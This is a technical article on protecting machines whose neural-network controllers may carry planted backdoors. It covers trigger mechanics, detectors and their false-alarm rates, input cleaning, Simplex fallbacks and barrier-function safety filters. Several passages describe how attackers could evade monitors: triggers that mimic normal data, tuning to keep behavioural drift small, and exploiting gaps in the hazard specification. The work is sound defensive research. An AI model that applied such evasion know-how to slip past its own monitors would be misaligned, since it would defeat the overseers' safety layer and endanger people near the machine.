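# Runtime assurance, safety shields and sensor redundancy against backdoored learned controllers

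## Why limit a controller's actions instead of searching for its backdoor

Runtime assurance methods keep a machine safe while it operates by using a trusted component to monitor a controller that nobody has fully verified and override commands that would lead to harm. Engineers now apply these methods to learned controllers, the neural networks that drive vehicles, robots and aircraft. Such a network, also called a policy, can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted during training that stays dormant until a particular input pattern, the trigger, appears. Many researchers have built tools that look for backdoors. Runtime assurance instead restricts what any command from the policy can do, without removing the backdoor.

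### The control loop and the attacker

A machine under automatic control repeats one cycle many times a second. Software uses measurements from sensors such as cameras, laser scanners and wheel encoders to compute a state estimate, which covers positions, speeds and obstacles. The policy maps this estimate, or in many recent systems the raw camera image, to a command. The actuators (motors, brakes, control surfaces) carry out the command, and the sensors then measure the new situation. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return robot movements, combine much of this chain in one network. Some of them return a sequence of future actions from one observation, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains, so a single image that contains a trigger can determine several movements.

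Suppose a delivery robot's policy has a backdoor whose trigger is a certain yellow sticker. For months the robot rolls along the pavement at walking pace and passes every test its owner runs. Then someone puts the sticker on a lamp post, it appears in the camera image, and the policy commands full acceleration. That command is a triggered action, meaning one the policy issues because the trigger is present. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern with two approximate equalities. On an ordinary input *x*, the backdoored policy acts like a clean one, π_bd(·|x) ≈ π_clean(·|x). On f(x), the same input with the trigger added, it acts like the attacker's target policy, π_bd(·|f(x)) ≈ π_target(·|f(x)). Ordinary testing samples inputs without the trigger, on which the backdoored and clean policies act almost the same.

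This literature assumes a powerful attacker. Yu and colleagues give the attacker complete control of the training process, data and rewards. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, give the example of a malicious insider who alters a driving agent's rewards so that it ignores stop signs near a certain sticker. The attacker also chooses the trigger, which may be a patch of pixels, a pattern spread over several time steps, an object in the room, or the movements of another agent. Attackers have several ways to plant a backdoor in a robot policy because developers fine-tune it on demonstrations from many sources, some unvetted, and because end users cannot audit the pipeline, a point Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make in *TrustVLA*. The defender usually receives a finished policy, lacks the means to retrain it, and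 does not know whether it contains a backdoor.

Runtime assurance assumes that, although the attacker controls the policy and the trigger, the sensors deliver correct measurements, the estimation software works as designed, and nobody has tampered with the safety layer. This layer is the trusted component between the policy and the actuators, and it can block, change or replace a command.

### Removing the backdoor, or detecting its activation

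Some defences find the backdoor and remove it before the policy goes into service. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) does this for agents that compete in games. It searches for opponent behaviour that makes the suspect agent's reward collapse, then trains the agent to unlearn its response. Two later methods, BIRD and SHINE, reconstruct the trigger and fine-tune the policy against it. Both work well against ordinary attacks. Yu and colleagues measured scores of 0.88 for BIRD and 1.07 for SHINE, where 1 means recovery to the clean policy's performance. The scores fell to 0.64 and 0.72 when the attacker had kept the rewards within normal bounds during training, which hides the anomaly that both methods look for. The whole procedure is also slow, taking BIRD 1.3 hours and SHINE 6.75 hours on Atari games.

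Removing a backdoor depends on reconstructing something close to the real trigger, and a defender who fails to find one cannot tell whether the policy is clean or the search was poor. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) wrote the backdoor into the agent's software as an if-statement that switches to a second, hostile policy when the trigger appears. PolicyCleanse then separated triggered steps from normal ones no better than chance. *TMT* (2026) repairs robot policies by training a copy of the policy to give the same action with and without the trigger in view, which raised task success under triggers to between 92.2% and 95.5%. But the training pairs every ordinary image with a triggered one, so the defender must already have the trigger.

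A defender can instead let the policy run and watch for the backdoor to activate. BehaviorGuard, by Yu and colleagues, monitors the probability p_k that the policy assigns to each action *k*. It records the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of this probability in clean runs, then computes a drift score at every step, ½ Σ_k ((p_k − μ_k)/σ_k)², which grows as the probabilities move away from their usual values. If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts to override the policy. At each step, it then has a one-half probability of replacing the policy's action with the most common action at that time step in clean runs. In the Atari game Breakout, the trigger cut the backdoored agent's average score from 445 to 33, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 518.

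That is an excellent result for a game. On a physical machine, the same design would let through the first four suspicious commands and roughly half of those after them. It also doesn't check that the replacement action is safe in the current situation, because it selects the reference action by time step. A left turn that suited step 400 of a clean run may lead a robot into a wall in another run. Yu and colleagues also leave for future work the case of an attacker who trains a backdoor specifically to keep the drift small.

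PolicyGuard, the method of Guo and Huang, needs only the observed states and actions, not the policy's internals. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an uncertainty (the posterior variance) with each prediction, to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. The variance is small for state-action pairs that resemble those episodes and large for pairs far from them, so a high variance marks a suspicious step. The model requires a complete episode, which isn't available at run time, so PolicyGuard joins the history so far to the endings of stored episodes and takes a trimmed average of the resulting variances. Over seven games, it reached an AUROC of 0.856 for triggers inserted into the observation and 0.859 for triggers formed by an opponent's moves. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered step scores higher than a random normal one, and guessing gives 0.5.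 PolicyGuard also worked against the if-statement backdoors.

Against Q-Incept, the newest attack that Guo and Huang tried, PolicyGuard caught 75% to 80% of triggered steps and raised a false alarm on about 10% of normal ones. At that rate, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would raise about one false alarm every second. Guo and Huang also tested attackers who know the method. When these attackers tuned the malicious actions to look normal, the backdoor either failed to take hold in training or visibly damaged ordinary play. This supports the method, but the evidence comes from two games and from backdoors that the agent had to learn. An attacker who writes the backdoor by hand as an if-statement would not face either problem.

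A more basic limit on detection is that the triggered behaviour can consist of individually plausible actions. *TMT* gives the example of a robot that suddenly drops the knife it is holding. Opening the gripper is a normal movement, and only its timing makes it dangerous. *TMT* therefore examines the internal activations of a vision-language-action policy. On tasks absent from its own training data, it detected 100%, 83.43% and 73.6% of triggered runs under three attacks, with false alarms on 0.57%, 8.57% and 0% of normal runs. Detection was lowest for the attack that opens the gripper. A run counts as detected if an alarm is raised at any point, so these rates alone do not show whether the alarm came before the harmful action.

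Even a perfect detector needs a trusted way to act on what it finds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that an alarm cannot prevent unsafe execution unless some component has the authority to intervene. Vyas and colleagues, whose activation classifier caught up to 92% of triggered episodes with 3% false positives, suggest handing control to a human operator or another fallback process.

### Cleaning the policy's input

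Some defences change the policy's inputs and leave the policy and its commands alone. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) masks suspicious regions of the camera image and fills them in again. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest mathematical version. Observations from normal operation vary in far fewer independent directions than they have numbers, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together, and so do related sensor readings. From a sample of clean observations, the method estimates the directions that carry most of the variation, which span the "safe subspace" *E*. It splits each new observation *s*, measured from the clean average, into a part inside *E* and a part at right angles to it, and passes only the part inside to the policy. If a trigger is entirely at right angles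 to *E*, this removes it, and the policy receives nearly what it would have received without the trigger.

Under that assumption about the trigger, Bharti and colleagues prove that the cleaned policy performs within ε of the best achievable after on the order of D/((1−γ)⁴ε²) clean interactions, where *D* is the dimension of the observation and γ is the discount factor that weighs later rewards against earlier ones. The proof covers every trigger outside *E*, but the attacker can choose a trigger that looks like normal data.

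Vyas and colleagues did this in Breakout, replacing the conspicuous white square of the original experiments with a missing wall tile. The gap fits the look of the game, although the rules never produce one at that spot. The projection removed the white square but left the missing tile in place, and changing the number of dimensions in the subspace made no substantial difference. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) later showed more precisely where the method fails, using controllers for mobile-phone networks. Recovery was complete under four attacks when the trigger lay outside *E*, and it declined as more of the trigger moved inside, because any linear projection onto *E* leaves the inside part unchanged. The projection also halved the Breakout score with no trigger present, from 445 to 212, in the comparison by Yu and colleagues.

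### A guarantee that covers every command

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System computed that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case. The system did not need a model of fainting pilots because it based its decision on the aircraft's path and the terrain. A similar system can override a backdoored policy's unsafe actions without a model of the backdoor.

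In the scheme that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the policy outputs only a desired command. The safety layer takes this command and the current state and outputs an actual command, which must keep the system safe and, as far as safety allows, stay close to the desired one. A system can be unsafe before any harm has occurred. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, for example, can no longer brake in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states in which no harm has occurred, from the smaller safe set, the states from which the system can still avoid the specified hazards at all future times.

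The delivery robot's safe set can be calculated in one line. If the robot can brake or accelerate at 1 m/s², it needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed *v*, so at distance *d* from a wall it is safe as long as v ≤ √(2d). This calculation doesn't depend on the sticker. Suppose the sticker appears when the robot is 2 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, and the policy commands full acceleration. The safety layer allows this for the next 0.75 metres because the robot could still stop. The robot then reaches the speed limit, at about 1.6 m/s with 1.25 metres left, and the layer overrides the command and brakes. The robot stops just at the wall, so in practice designers make the layer intervene a little earlier.

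The general argument has the same form. Let *S* be the safe set, and for each state *x* in *S* let A(x) be the set of commands that keep the next state in *S*. *S* is defined so that A(x) always contains at least one command. The safety layer passes the policy's command if it belongs to A(x) and otherwise substitutes one that does. By induction, a system that starts in *S* never leaves it. This holds whatever commands the policy issues, including those it issues when a sticker triggers its backdoor, so the defender never has to learn what the trigger is. Hobbs and colleagues state that safety then holds for all time "regardless of the chosen primary controller".

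A detector tries to tell triggered commands from normal ones, and an attacker can work to make the two look alike. With a safety layer, a triggered command that passes is safe with respect to the hazards the designers specified. Verifying the layer also takes the same effort however complex the policy becomes, and engineers need not repeat it when the policy changes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives a safety proof that uses no internal information about either the unverified controller or the one that replaces it.

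The names for these layers overlap. A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. A backup controller is a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the layer refuses the policy's command. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that roboticists use "shielding" for online filtering in general, while in formal methods a shield can mean a controller computed from a specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. Aviation has gone furthest towards accepting such designs. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) called runtime assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers and named ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first recommendations for doing so.

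### What the guarantee depends on

Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in a controller and cannot fully replace it. Engineers have little such confidence in a policy of unknown origin, so safety depends almost entirely on the guarantee's four conditions: the hazard specification, the dynamics model, the state estimate, and the integrity of the safety layer.

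The safety layer prevents only the hazards in its specification. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term specification error for a hazard missing from the constraints a system uses to judge its plans. If the constraints on a robot arm cover collisions and joint speeds, a policy that drops a knife violates none of them. Residual harm is the damage a triggered policy can still do while the safety layer works as designed, and an attacker who knows the specification can aim for it.

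A model of the machine's dynamics determines which commands belong to A(x). Real systems deviate from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. If wet leaves halve the delivery robot's braking to 0.5 m/s², the layer still permits 2 m/s at 2 metres from the wall, but the robot now needs 4 metres to stop and hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. The usual answer is to model a range of behaviour and use a safe set that holds for the worst case in that range. This protects only against deviations that someone thought to include, and it makes the robot slower on dry ground.

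The safety layer takes *x* from the state estimate, which *Physical AI* requires to be fresh and to come with justified error bounds. Whether a backdoor trigger corrupts this estimate depends on the trigger's form. A sticker on a lamp post changes the camera image but not the distance to the wall, which a laser scanner still measures correctly. In Uddin and colleagues' network controllers, the attacker instead alters the data stream, so the policy receives a false state while the system evolves from the true one. A safety layer that reads the same stream computes a correct answer for the false state. *Towards Safe World Models* explains that, even without an attacker, software that treats an outdated sensor reading as current evaluates possible actions from the wrong starting point.

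Last, the safety layer must be free of the attacker's influence and have final control over the actuators. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a design in which the layer is completely independent of the neural network it monitors. The F-16's collision avoidance system runs hardware and software checks on its own manoeuvre requests. Independence is harder to maintain when the policy and the safety layer run on one computer, or arrive from one supplier in the same software update.

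## Switching to a trusted backup controller: the Simplex architecture

The F-16's collision avoidance system leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is close to hitting the ground, and then flies its own recovery manoeuvre. The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to any controller that engineers cannot verify. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes its original purpose as letting engineers upgrade the control software of a running machine. If the new version misbehaved, a simpler one took over. A policy from an untrusted source is like the new version, except that an attacker may have chosen when it misbehaves.

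### The three components and their origin

A Simplex system consists of an advanced controller, a backup controller and a decision module. The advanced controller, here the learned policy, performs the task. The backup controller, which most papers call the baseline controller, is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine within its safety specification. The decision module reads the state once per control cycle and chooses which controller's command goes to the actuators.

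The general argument for this design comes from *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001). Sha questioned the widespread belief that building several diverse versions of software makes it robust, and proposed a kind of forward recovery, which moves a failing system on to a good state. Backward recovery instead returns the system to a saved earlier state. A car that has just accelerated towards a wall cannot return to an earlier state, so only forward recovery is available. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes Sha's architecture as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem.

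*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture that draws on Sha's slides, measures reliability by R(t) = e^(−λt), the probability that a system with failure rate λ runs for a time *t* without failing. A controller that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-hour mission. A backdoored policy can't be given such a figure, because the attacker decides when it fails. Simplex doesn't need the policy's failure rate, because safety depends on the reliability of the backup controller and the decision module, the components that engineers can examine.

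The backup controller doesn't need to be able to do the policy's job. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models, with emergency braking, a safe hover or driving at restricted speed as possible backups. They describe this as separating capability from authority, because the large model proposes commands, which take effect only while the conditions for safety hold.

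### The recoverable region and the switching rule

A backup controller can keep the machine safe only from some states, which Maderbacher and colleagues call the recoverable region. They define this region, *R*, by two properties. It contains no state from *Bad*, the set of states that violate the specification (R ∩ Bad = ∅), and a machine that starts in *R* under the backup controller never leaves it (Reach∞(R) ⊆ R, where Reach∞(R) is the set of states the machine can reach from *R* under the backup). The recoverable region always lies within the safe set and is usually smaller, because it includes only the states from which this particular backup controller can keep the machine safe.

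The decision module must check more than whether the current state is recoverable, because the policy will act for a whole decision period before the next check.

Let *T* be the length of that period. If the decision module lets the policy act now, the machine must avoid any violation for the next *T* seconds and then be in *R*, so that the backup can take over. Because a triggered policy could issue any command, the decision module must switch to the backup if any command the actuators can carry out could take the state outside *R* during the next period. This rule ensures that the machine is in *R* at every check while the policy has control, and the definition of *R* ensures that it stays there once the backup takes over.

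Many designs use a less restrictive rule that tests only the command the policy has issued. In each cycle, the decision module of Maderbacher and colleagues computes every state that this command could lead to by the end of the cycle. If all of them lie in *R*, the actuators receive the policy's command, and otherwise they receive the backup's. Their region covers combinations of the machine's state and the backup's internal state, because a backup controller may have memory, such as its current mode.

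### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and has a backup controller that brakes at 6 m/s². The backup needs v²/12 metres to stop from speed *v*, so the recoverable region is the set of states in which the obstacle is at least that far away. At 20 m/s this distance is 33.3 m, and if the backup could take over instantly, the decision module could wait until the vehicle was that close before switching.

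Now suppose the decision module runs every 0.1 s and a triggered policy can accelerate the vehicle at up to 3 m/s². In one period the vehicle covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m and reaches 20.3 m/s. From that speed the backup needs 20.3²/12 = 34.34 m to stop, so the switch must happen about 2.015 + 34.34 = 36.4 m from the obstacle. Of the three extra metres, about two come from the distance covered during the period and one from the extra speed.

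For any speed *v*, backup braking *b*, worst-case acceleration *a* and period *T*, the switching distance is

d = v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)(vT + ½aT²).

A decision module that ignored the second term would permit one more command at, say, 33.4 m. If the policy then accelerated, the vehicle would be 31.4 m from the obstacle and moving at 20.3 m/s when braking began, and would hit it at about 6 m/s.

A decision module that tests the actual command can sometimes switch later. If the policy commands a constant speed, *a* is zero and the switch can come at 35.3 m. Lengthening the period between checks adds far more distance than this removes. The worst-case switching distance rises to 48.9 m with half a second between checks and to 65.6 m with a full second. This matters for vision-language-action models that return several future movements from a single image, because if the decision module checks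 the sequence once and cannot interrupt it, *T* is the duration of the whole sequence.

### Computing the region

The braking region has a formula because the vehicle moves along a line. For other systems, engineers often use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory under the backup controller. Suppose a vehicle must stay within 1 m of the centre of its lane. Let *p* be its offset in metres and *v* its sideways speed, and let the backup steer so that the sideways acceleration is −p − v. The function V = 1.5p² + pv + v² then changes at the rate −p² − v², so it never increases. A vehicle that starts with V ≤ c therefore keeps V ≤ c, and these states form an ellipse in the plane of *p* and *v*. The largest ellipse within the 1 m limit has c = 1.25. Inside it, the backup never commands more than about 1.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which the steering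 must be able to deliver.

With more state variables, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. If the dynamics and constraints are all linear, engineers can find the backup controller and its ellipsoid together by solving a linear matrix inequality, a kind of optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* says that nonlinear systems have no such direct method, and that this is why Simplex has not spread further.

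An ellipsoid also leaves out states from which the machine could recover. At 0.5 m from the lane centre, the ellipse above permits an outward drift of up to 0.72 m/s, but steering at the full 1.2 m/s² could stop a drift of 1.1 m/s in the remaining half metre. The policy cannot use the speeds in between, even when no trigger is present. This is partly because stability is a stronger condition than invariance, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. A Lyapunov function is used to prove that the machine settles down, while safety only requires that it stay inside the region.

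Reachability analysis can find recoverable regions that aren't ellipsoids. Starting from a set of initial states, software computes a chain of sets that together cover every trajectory the machine could follow under the backup controller. When a new set lies inside the ones already computed, the analysis has reached a fixpoint, and the machine never leaves the union of the sets. If that union contains no unsafe state, it is a recoverable region. Exact reachability is undecidable in general for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete modes, so the software overestimates the reachable sets. Overestimating can't make an unsafe region look recoverable, but the errors accumulate, so the analysis may not reach a fixpoint or may prove only a small region recoverable.

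Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the region during operation. They illustrate this with a single variable *x* that must stay between −3 and 8 and can rise by 2 or fall by 1 in each cycle. Their first analysis proves the backup safe only between −1 and 2. The advanced controller steers *x* towards high values and soon issues a command that would raise it to 4. The software then proves that the backup is safe from 4 too and extends the region. At 6 the proof fails, because the backup would let *x* rise past 8. A repair procedure searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region, finds that two downward steps suffice, and adds them to the backup. After one more repair the region runs from −1 to 8.

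This procedure remains sound with a backdoored policy because a state enters the region only with a proof. If the computer cannot finish the proof within the cycle, the backup takes over temporarily and the result becomes available later. But the procedure adapts to what the policy attempts, so a triggered policy will eventually have a larger region to operate in than the engineers verified at the start.

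Designers can also avoid describing the recoverable region. Hobbs and colleagues explain that they need only a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. The layer then simulates the manoeuvre from a given state and treats that state as recoverable if the manoeuvre ends in the safe set.

### Checking a plan at run time: Black-Box Simplex

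Black-Box Simplex goes further by not requiring a verified backup controller. In classical Simplex, the backup must be safe from every state the policy may enter. Sheikhi and colleagues observe that the machine needs only one safe plan for its present state, which a computer can check during operation. The decision module therefore stores a "permanently safe" sequence of commands, one that keeps the machine within its constraints if it executes each command in turn and then repeats the last one forever.

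In each cycle, the policy proposes one command. The backup controller builds a candidate sequence that starts with this command and continues with its own commands, for instance braking to a stop. The decision module predicts the result and replaces the stored sequence with the candidate only if that result is permanently safe. The machine then executes the first command of the stored sequence and deletes it. In the braking example, the candidate would be 0.1 s of the policy's command followed by braking at 6 m/s², and the module would reject full acceleration at any distance below 36.4 m.

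The safety proof is by induction. The stored sequence is assumed to be permanently safe at the start. The module replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence, and such a sequence stays permanently safe after the machine carries out its first command. Every command that reaches the actuators therefore belongs to a permanently safe sequence.

Sheikhi and colleagues prove this for any outputs of the policy and the backup controller, so even if an attacker had planted backdoors in both, the machine would still execute the last plan that passed the check. Only the decision module, the model it uses for prediction, and the initial plan need to be trusted. The initial plan is much easier to supply than a safe controller, since a parked vehicle can stay parked.

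Even a module that rejects everything is safe, so a second theorem states when the policy keeps full control. Each of the policy's commands must leave the machine in a state from which a safe plan exists, the backup must find such a plan whenever there is one, and the module must accept it. Since the module tests a new candidate in every cycle, it can also return control to the policy after a rejection. Neural Simplex, a related design, combines this step with retraining the policy.

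### Robots and F-16s in simulation

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In one, robots start at rest, evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10, and each must reach the opposite side, so their direct paths all cross at the centre. The advanced controller steers the robots towards their targets, and the backup steers them out of the circle. Both controllers use numerical optimisation, which the researchers cut short so that they sometimes returned unsafe commands. The decision module accepts a plan if every pair of robots stays at least 1.7 apart and no two robots are on crossing courses at the end.

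With seven robots, the backup itself produced an unsafe plan at step 11, but the plan stored one step earlier brought all the robots out safely. In a run with twelve, the module rejected ten proposals, every robot reached its target, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 to each other. But in a larger series of 20 runs for each group size, an average of only 8% of the robots reached their targets in groups of twelve, and none did in groups of thirteen or more. The module would send the whole group outwards, hand control back, and send the group outwards again a few steps later.

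To reduce this, Sheikhi and colleagues blend the commands. If the proposed plan fails the check, the module replaces one robot's part with its part of the stored plan, checks again, and continues robot by robot until the plan passes. If it replaces every part, the result is the stored plan, so the method is as safe as before. Blending raised the share of robots that reached their targets to 99% with twelve robots, 94% with thirteen and 59% with sixteen. The safety proof holds whichever robot the module overrides, so if only one robot had a triggered backdoor, the module might well leave its command in place and divert a neighbour.

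The other simulation used F-16s flying at 807 feet per second from evenly spaced positions towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers designed ACAS Xu for encounters between two aircraft, and nobody had proved the networks safe. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart. With seven aircraft, the networks alone allowed a separation of 277 feet. They also failed with fifteen, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart and the aircraft settled into an unprogrammed roundabout pattern. When both methods were safe, Black-Box Simplex intervened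 less. With four aircraft, the networks kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet on straighter paths.

These are good results for a system with 240 state variables, but the prediction and the simulated flight used the same model, so the runs do not test what happens when the model is wrong. Real use would also need faster code or several processors. The software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop. At that rate, checking a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the module made a decision every two seconds.

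### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, built a fallback of this kind around a neural network that guides an aircraft on the ground. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) starts from DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, which requires engineers to show that a program meets its requirements and has no unintended functions. For ordinary code, they run tests derived from the requirements and investigate any code the tests never exercise. This fails for a neural network because its code cannot be traced to any requirement. A backdoor is an unintended function in this sense. Cofer accepts that the network may contain such functions and designs the system around it so that they cannot affect safety.

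The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and the steering follows this estimate. The aircraft must stay on the pavement and should not stop on the runway unnecessarily. Three monitors compute the distance without using the network. The preferred one integrates the velocity signal from GPS. If GPS is unavailable or less accurate, a conventional computer-vision program finds the painted line in the image. If neither is available, an inertial monitor integrates acceleration from the last good estimate. A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence.

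A separate component, the contingency manager, compares the current position and the predicted stopping position with safety limits and orders normal operation, slow speed or a halt. The predicted stopping position plays the role of the recoverable region. Slowing down first helps because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates. Engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

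To make the network misbehave, the team trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. In another run, they trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. According to Collins Aerospace's project page, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and had support from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

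The demonstration shows that monitors that measure the aircraft's position can catch a faulty network whatever the cause of the fault. It is weaker evidence of how often they would, since Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or the rate of needless stops. A backdoor may also be harder to contain than poor training, because a trigger could cause an abrupt turn close to the pavement's edge. The predicted stopping point would therefore have to allow for the sharpest turn the aircraft can make, as the braking example allows for the strongest acceleration.

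A fourth monitor estimates whether the current image resembles the training data, and the system uses it to decide when to resume normal operation after a temporary slowdown or halt. If the attacker planted the backdoor by poisoning that data, the data include images with the trigger, so the monitor may rate a triggered image as normal and let the system resume. The position monitors would then have to stop the aircraft again.

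Collins later used the same approach in the air. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural planner and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around another aircraft. The runtime assurance software predicts the other aircraft's path and both routes, checks whether each route keeps the required separation, and selects a plan. The tests included moving weather and a network that the team had deliberately made defective.

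### Where switching fails

Switching requires a safe backup. A car can usually pull over and stop, but braking is a safe backup only where standing still is safe, which it isn't on a level crossing. The taxiing system also treats a halt on the runway as something to avoid. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Sheikhi and colleagues suggest that a swarm could fly in circles that do not intersect, which gives a human time to intervene. This protects the swarm only while no other aircraft enters the circles. If the analysis of Maderbacher and colleagues finds that the backup can reach a violating state, their software stops, because no correct switching logic can be built on a faulty backup. Black-Box Simplex tolerates a faulty backup but still needs some safe plan to exist. Cofer questions whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.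 They clearly can for lane keeping, but it is much less clear that they can for a robot that handles food or helps a patient out of bed.

An error in the model undermines both the engineers' proof that the backup is safe and the decision module's prediction of the next period. Sheikhi and colleagues allow for errors by predicting sets of states instead of single paths. For seven robots, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in position and velocity, the calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds, or about 2 with small random disturbances at every step. However, the sets grow over time because a fixed sequence of commands doesn't correct errors along the way. Larger sets lead to more rejections, so designers have an incentive to assume small errors. An accidental fault rarely coincides with an icy road, but an attacker can exploit this incentive by choosing a trigger that appears only in winter scenes,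 when the brakes are weakest.

Finally, the switch can come too late even if the backup and the region are correct. The period *T* has to include the age of the sensor reading, the computing time and the delay before the actuators respond. If the vehicle in the braking example needs 0.3 s to build up brake pressure and the designers left this delay out of *T*, it travels another 6.1 m at 20.3 m/s and hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. Black-Box Simplex handles slow computation because the module can abandon a check that takes too long and continue with the stored plan. It also needs a time limit for the policy, which may enter an infinite loop and return no command. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot crash the decision module's operating system. Malware in the controller's computer is another reason to separate them.

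## Correcting unsafe commands with control barrier functions

In a Simplex system, the actuators receive either the policy's command or the backup's. Near the edge of the recoverable region, the machine may alternate between full acceleration and full braking. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. A safety filter based on a control barrier function changes the policy's command only as much as safety requires, so the correction usually starts small and grows as the danger approaches.

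### The barrier condition and the quadratic program

A barrier function *h* gives every state a number that serves as a safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, *h* is large and may fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, and on the edge itself the margin may not fall at all.

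The command enters this condition through dh/dt. Many machines have dynamics of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where *x* is the state, *u* is the command, *f* describes how the machine moves without a command, and *g* describes the effect of the command. The chain rule gives dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u. Once the state is known, everything here except *u* is fixed, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality in the command.

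In every control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) and u ∈ U,

where U is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out. This is a quadratic program, meaning that the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear. Solvers handle such problems in milliseconds and find a solution whenever one exists. If the policy's command already satisfies the constraints, it is the solution and passes unchanged. Otherwise the actuators receive the nearest command that does satisfy them.

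When a command has several components, the filter may correct one and leave the others unchanged. Suppose a policy commands a robot to move towards a wall at 1 m/s and sideways at 1 m/s, and the barrier condition permits only 0.2 m/s towards the wall. The robot moves towards the wall at 0.2 m/s and sideways at 1 m/s. This is useful when the policy is working normally, because the task continues. If a backdoor trigger caused the command, the robot still carries out the sideways part, and only a constraint on sideways motion would prevent it.

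### The delivery robot, worked through

The delivery robot from the first section can brake or accelerate at 1 m/s². Let x1 be its position relative to the wall in metres, so that x1 = 0 at the wall and x1 must stay at or below 0. Let x2 be its speed towards the wall. The robot can still stop if x2 ≤ √(−2x1), and squaring this gives the barrier function that Hobbs and colleagues use for the same model:

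h = −2x1 − x2².

This formula is for a robot moving towards the wall. A robot that is moving away is safe at any x1 ≤ 0. Since x1 changes at the rate x2 and x2 changes at the rate *u*,

dh/dt = −2x2 − 2x2u = −2x2(1 + u).

With α(h) = 2h, the barrier condition becomes −2x2(1 + u) ≥ −2h, which rearranges to

u ≤ h/x2 − 1.

Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s when the yellow sticker appears and the policy commands full acceleration, u = 1. What the motors receive depends on the distance to the wall:

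| Position x1 | Margin h | Largest permitted u | Command executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 m | 3 | 2 | 1 (full acceleration, unchanged) |
| −1 m | 1 | 0 | 0 (constant speed) |
| −0.5 m | 0 | −1 | −1 (full braking) |

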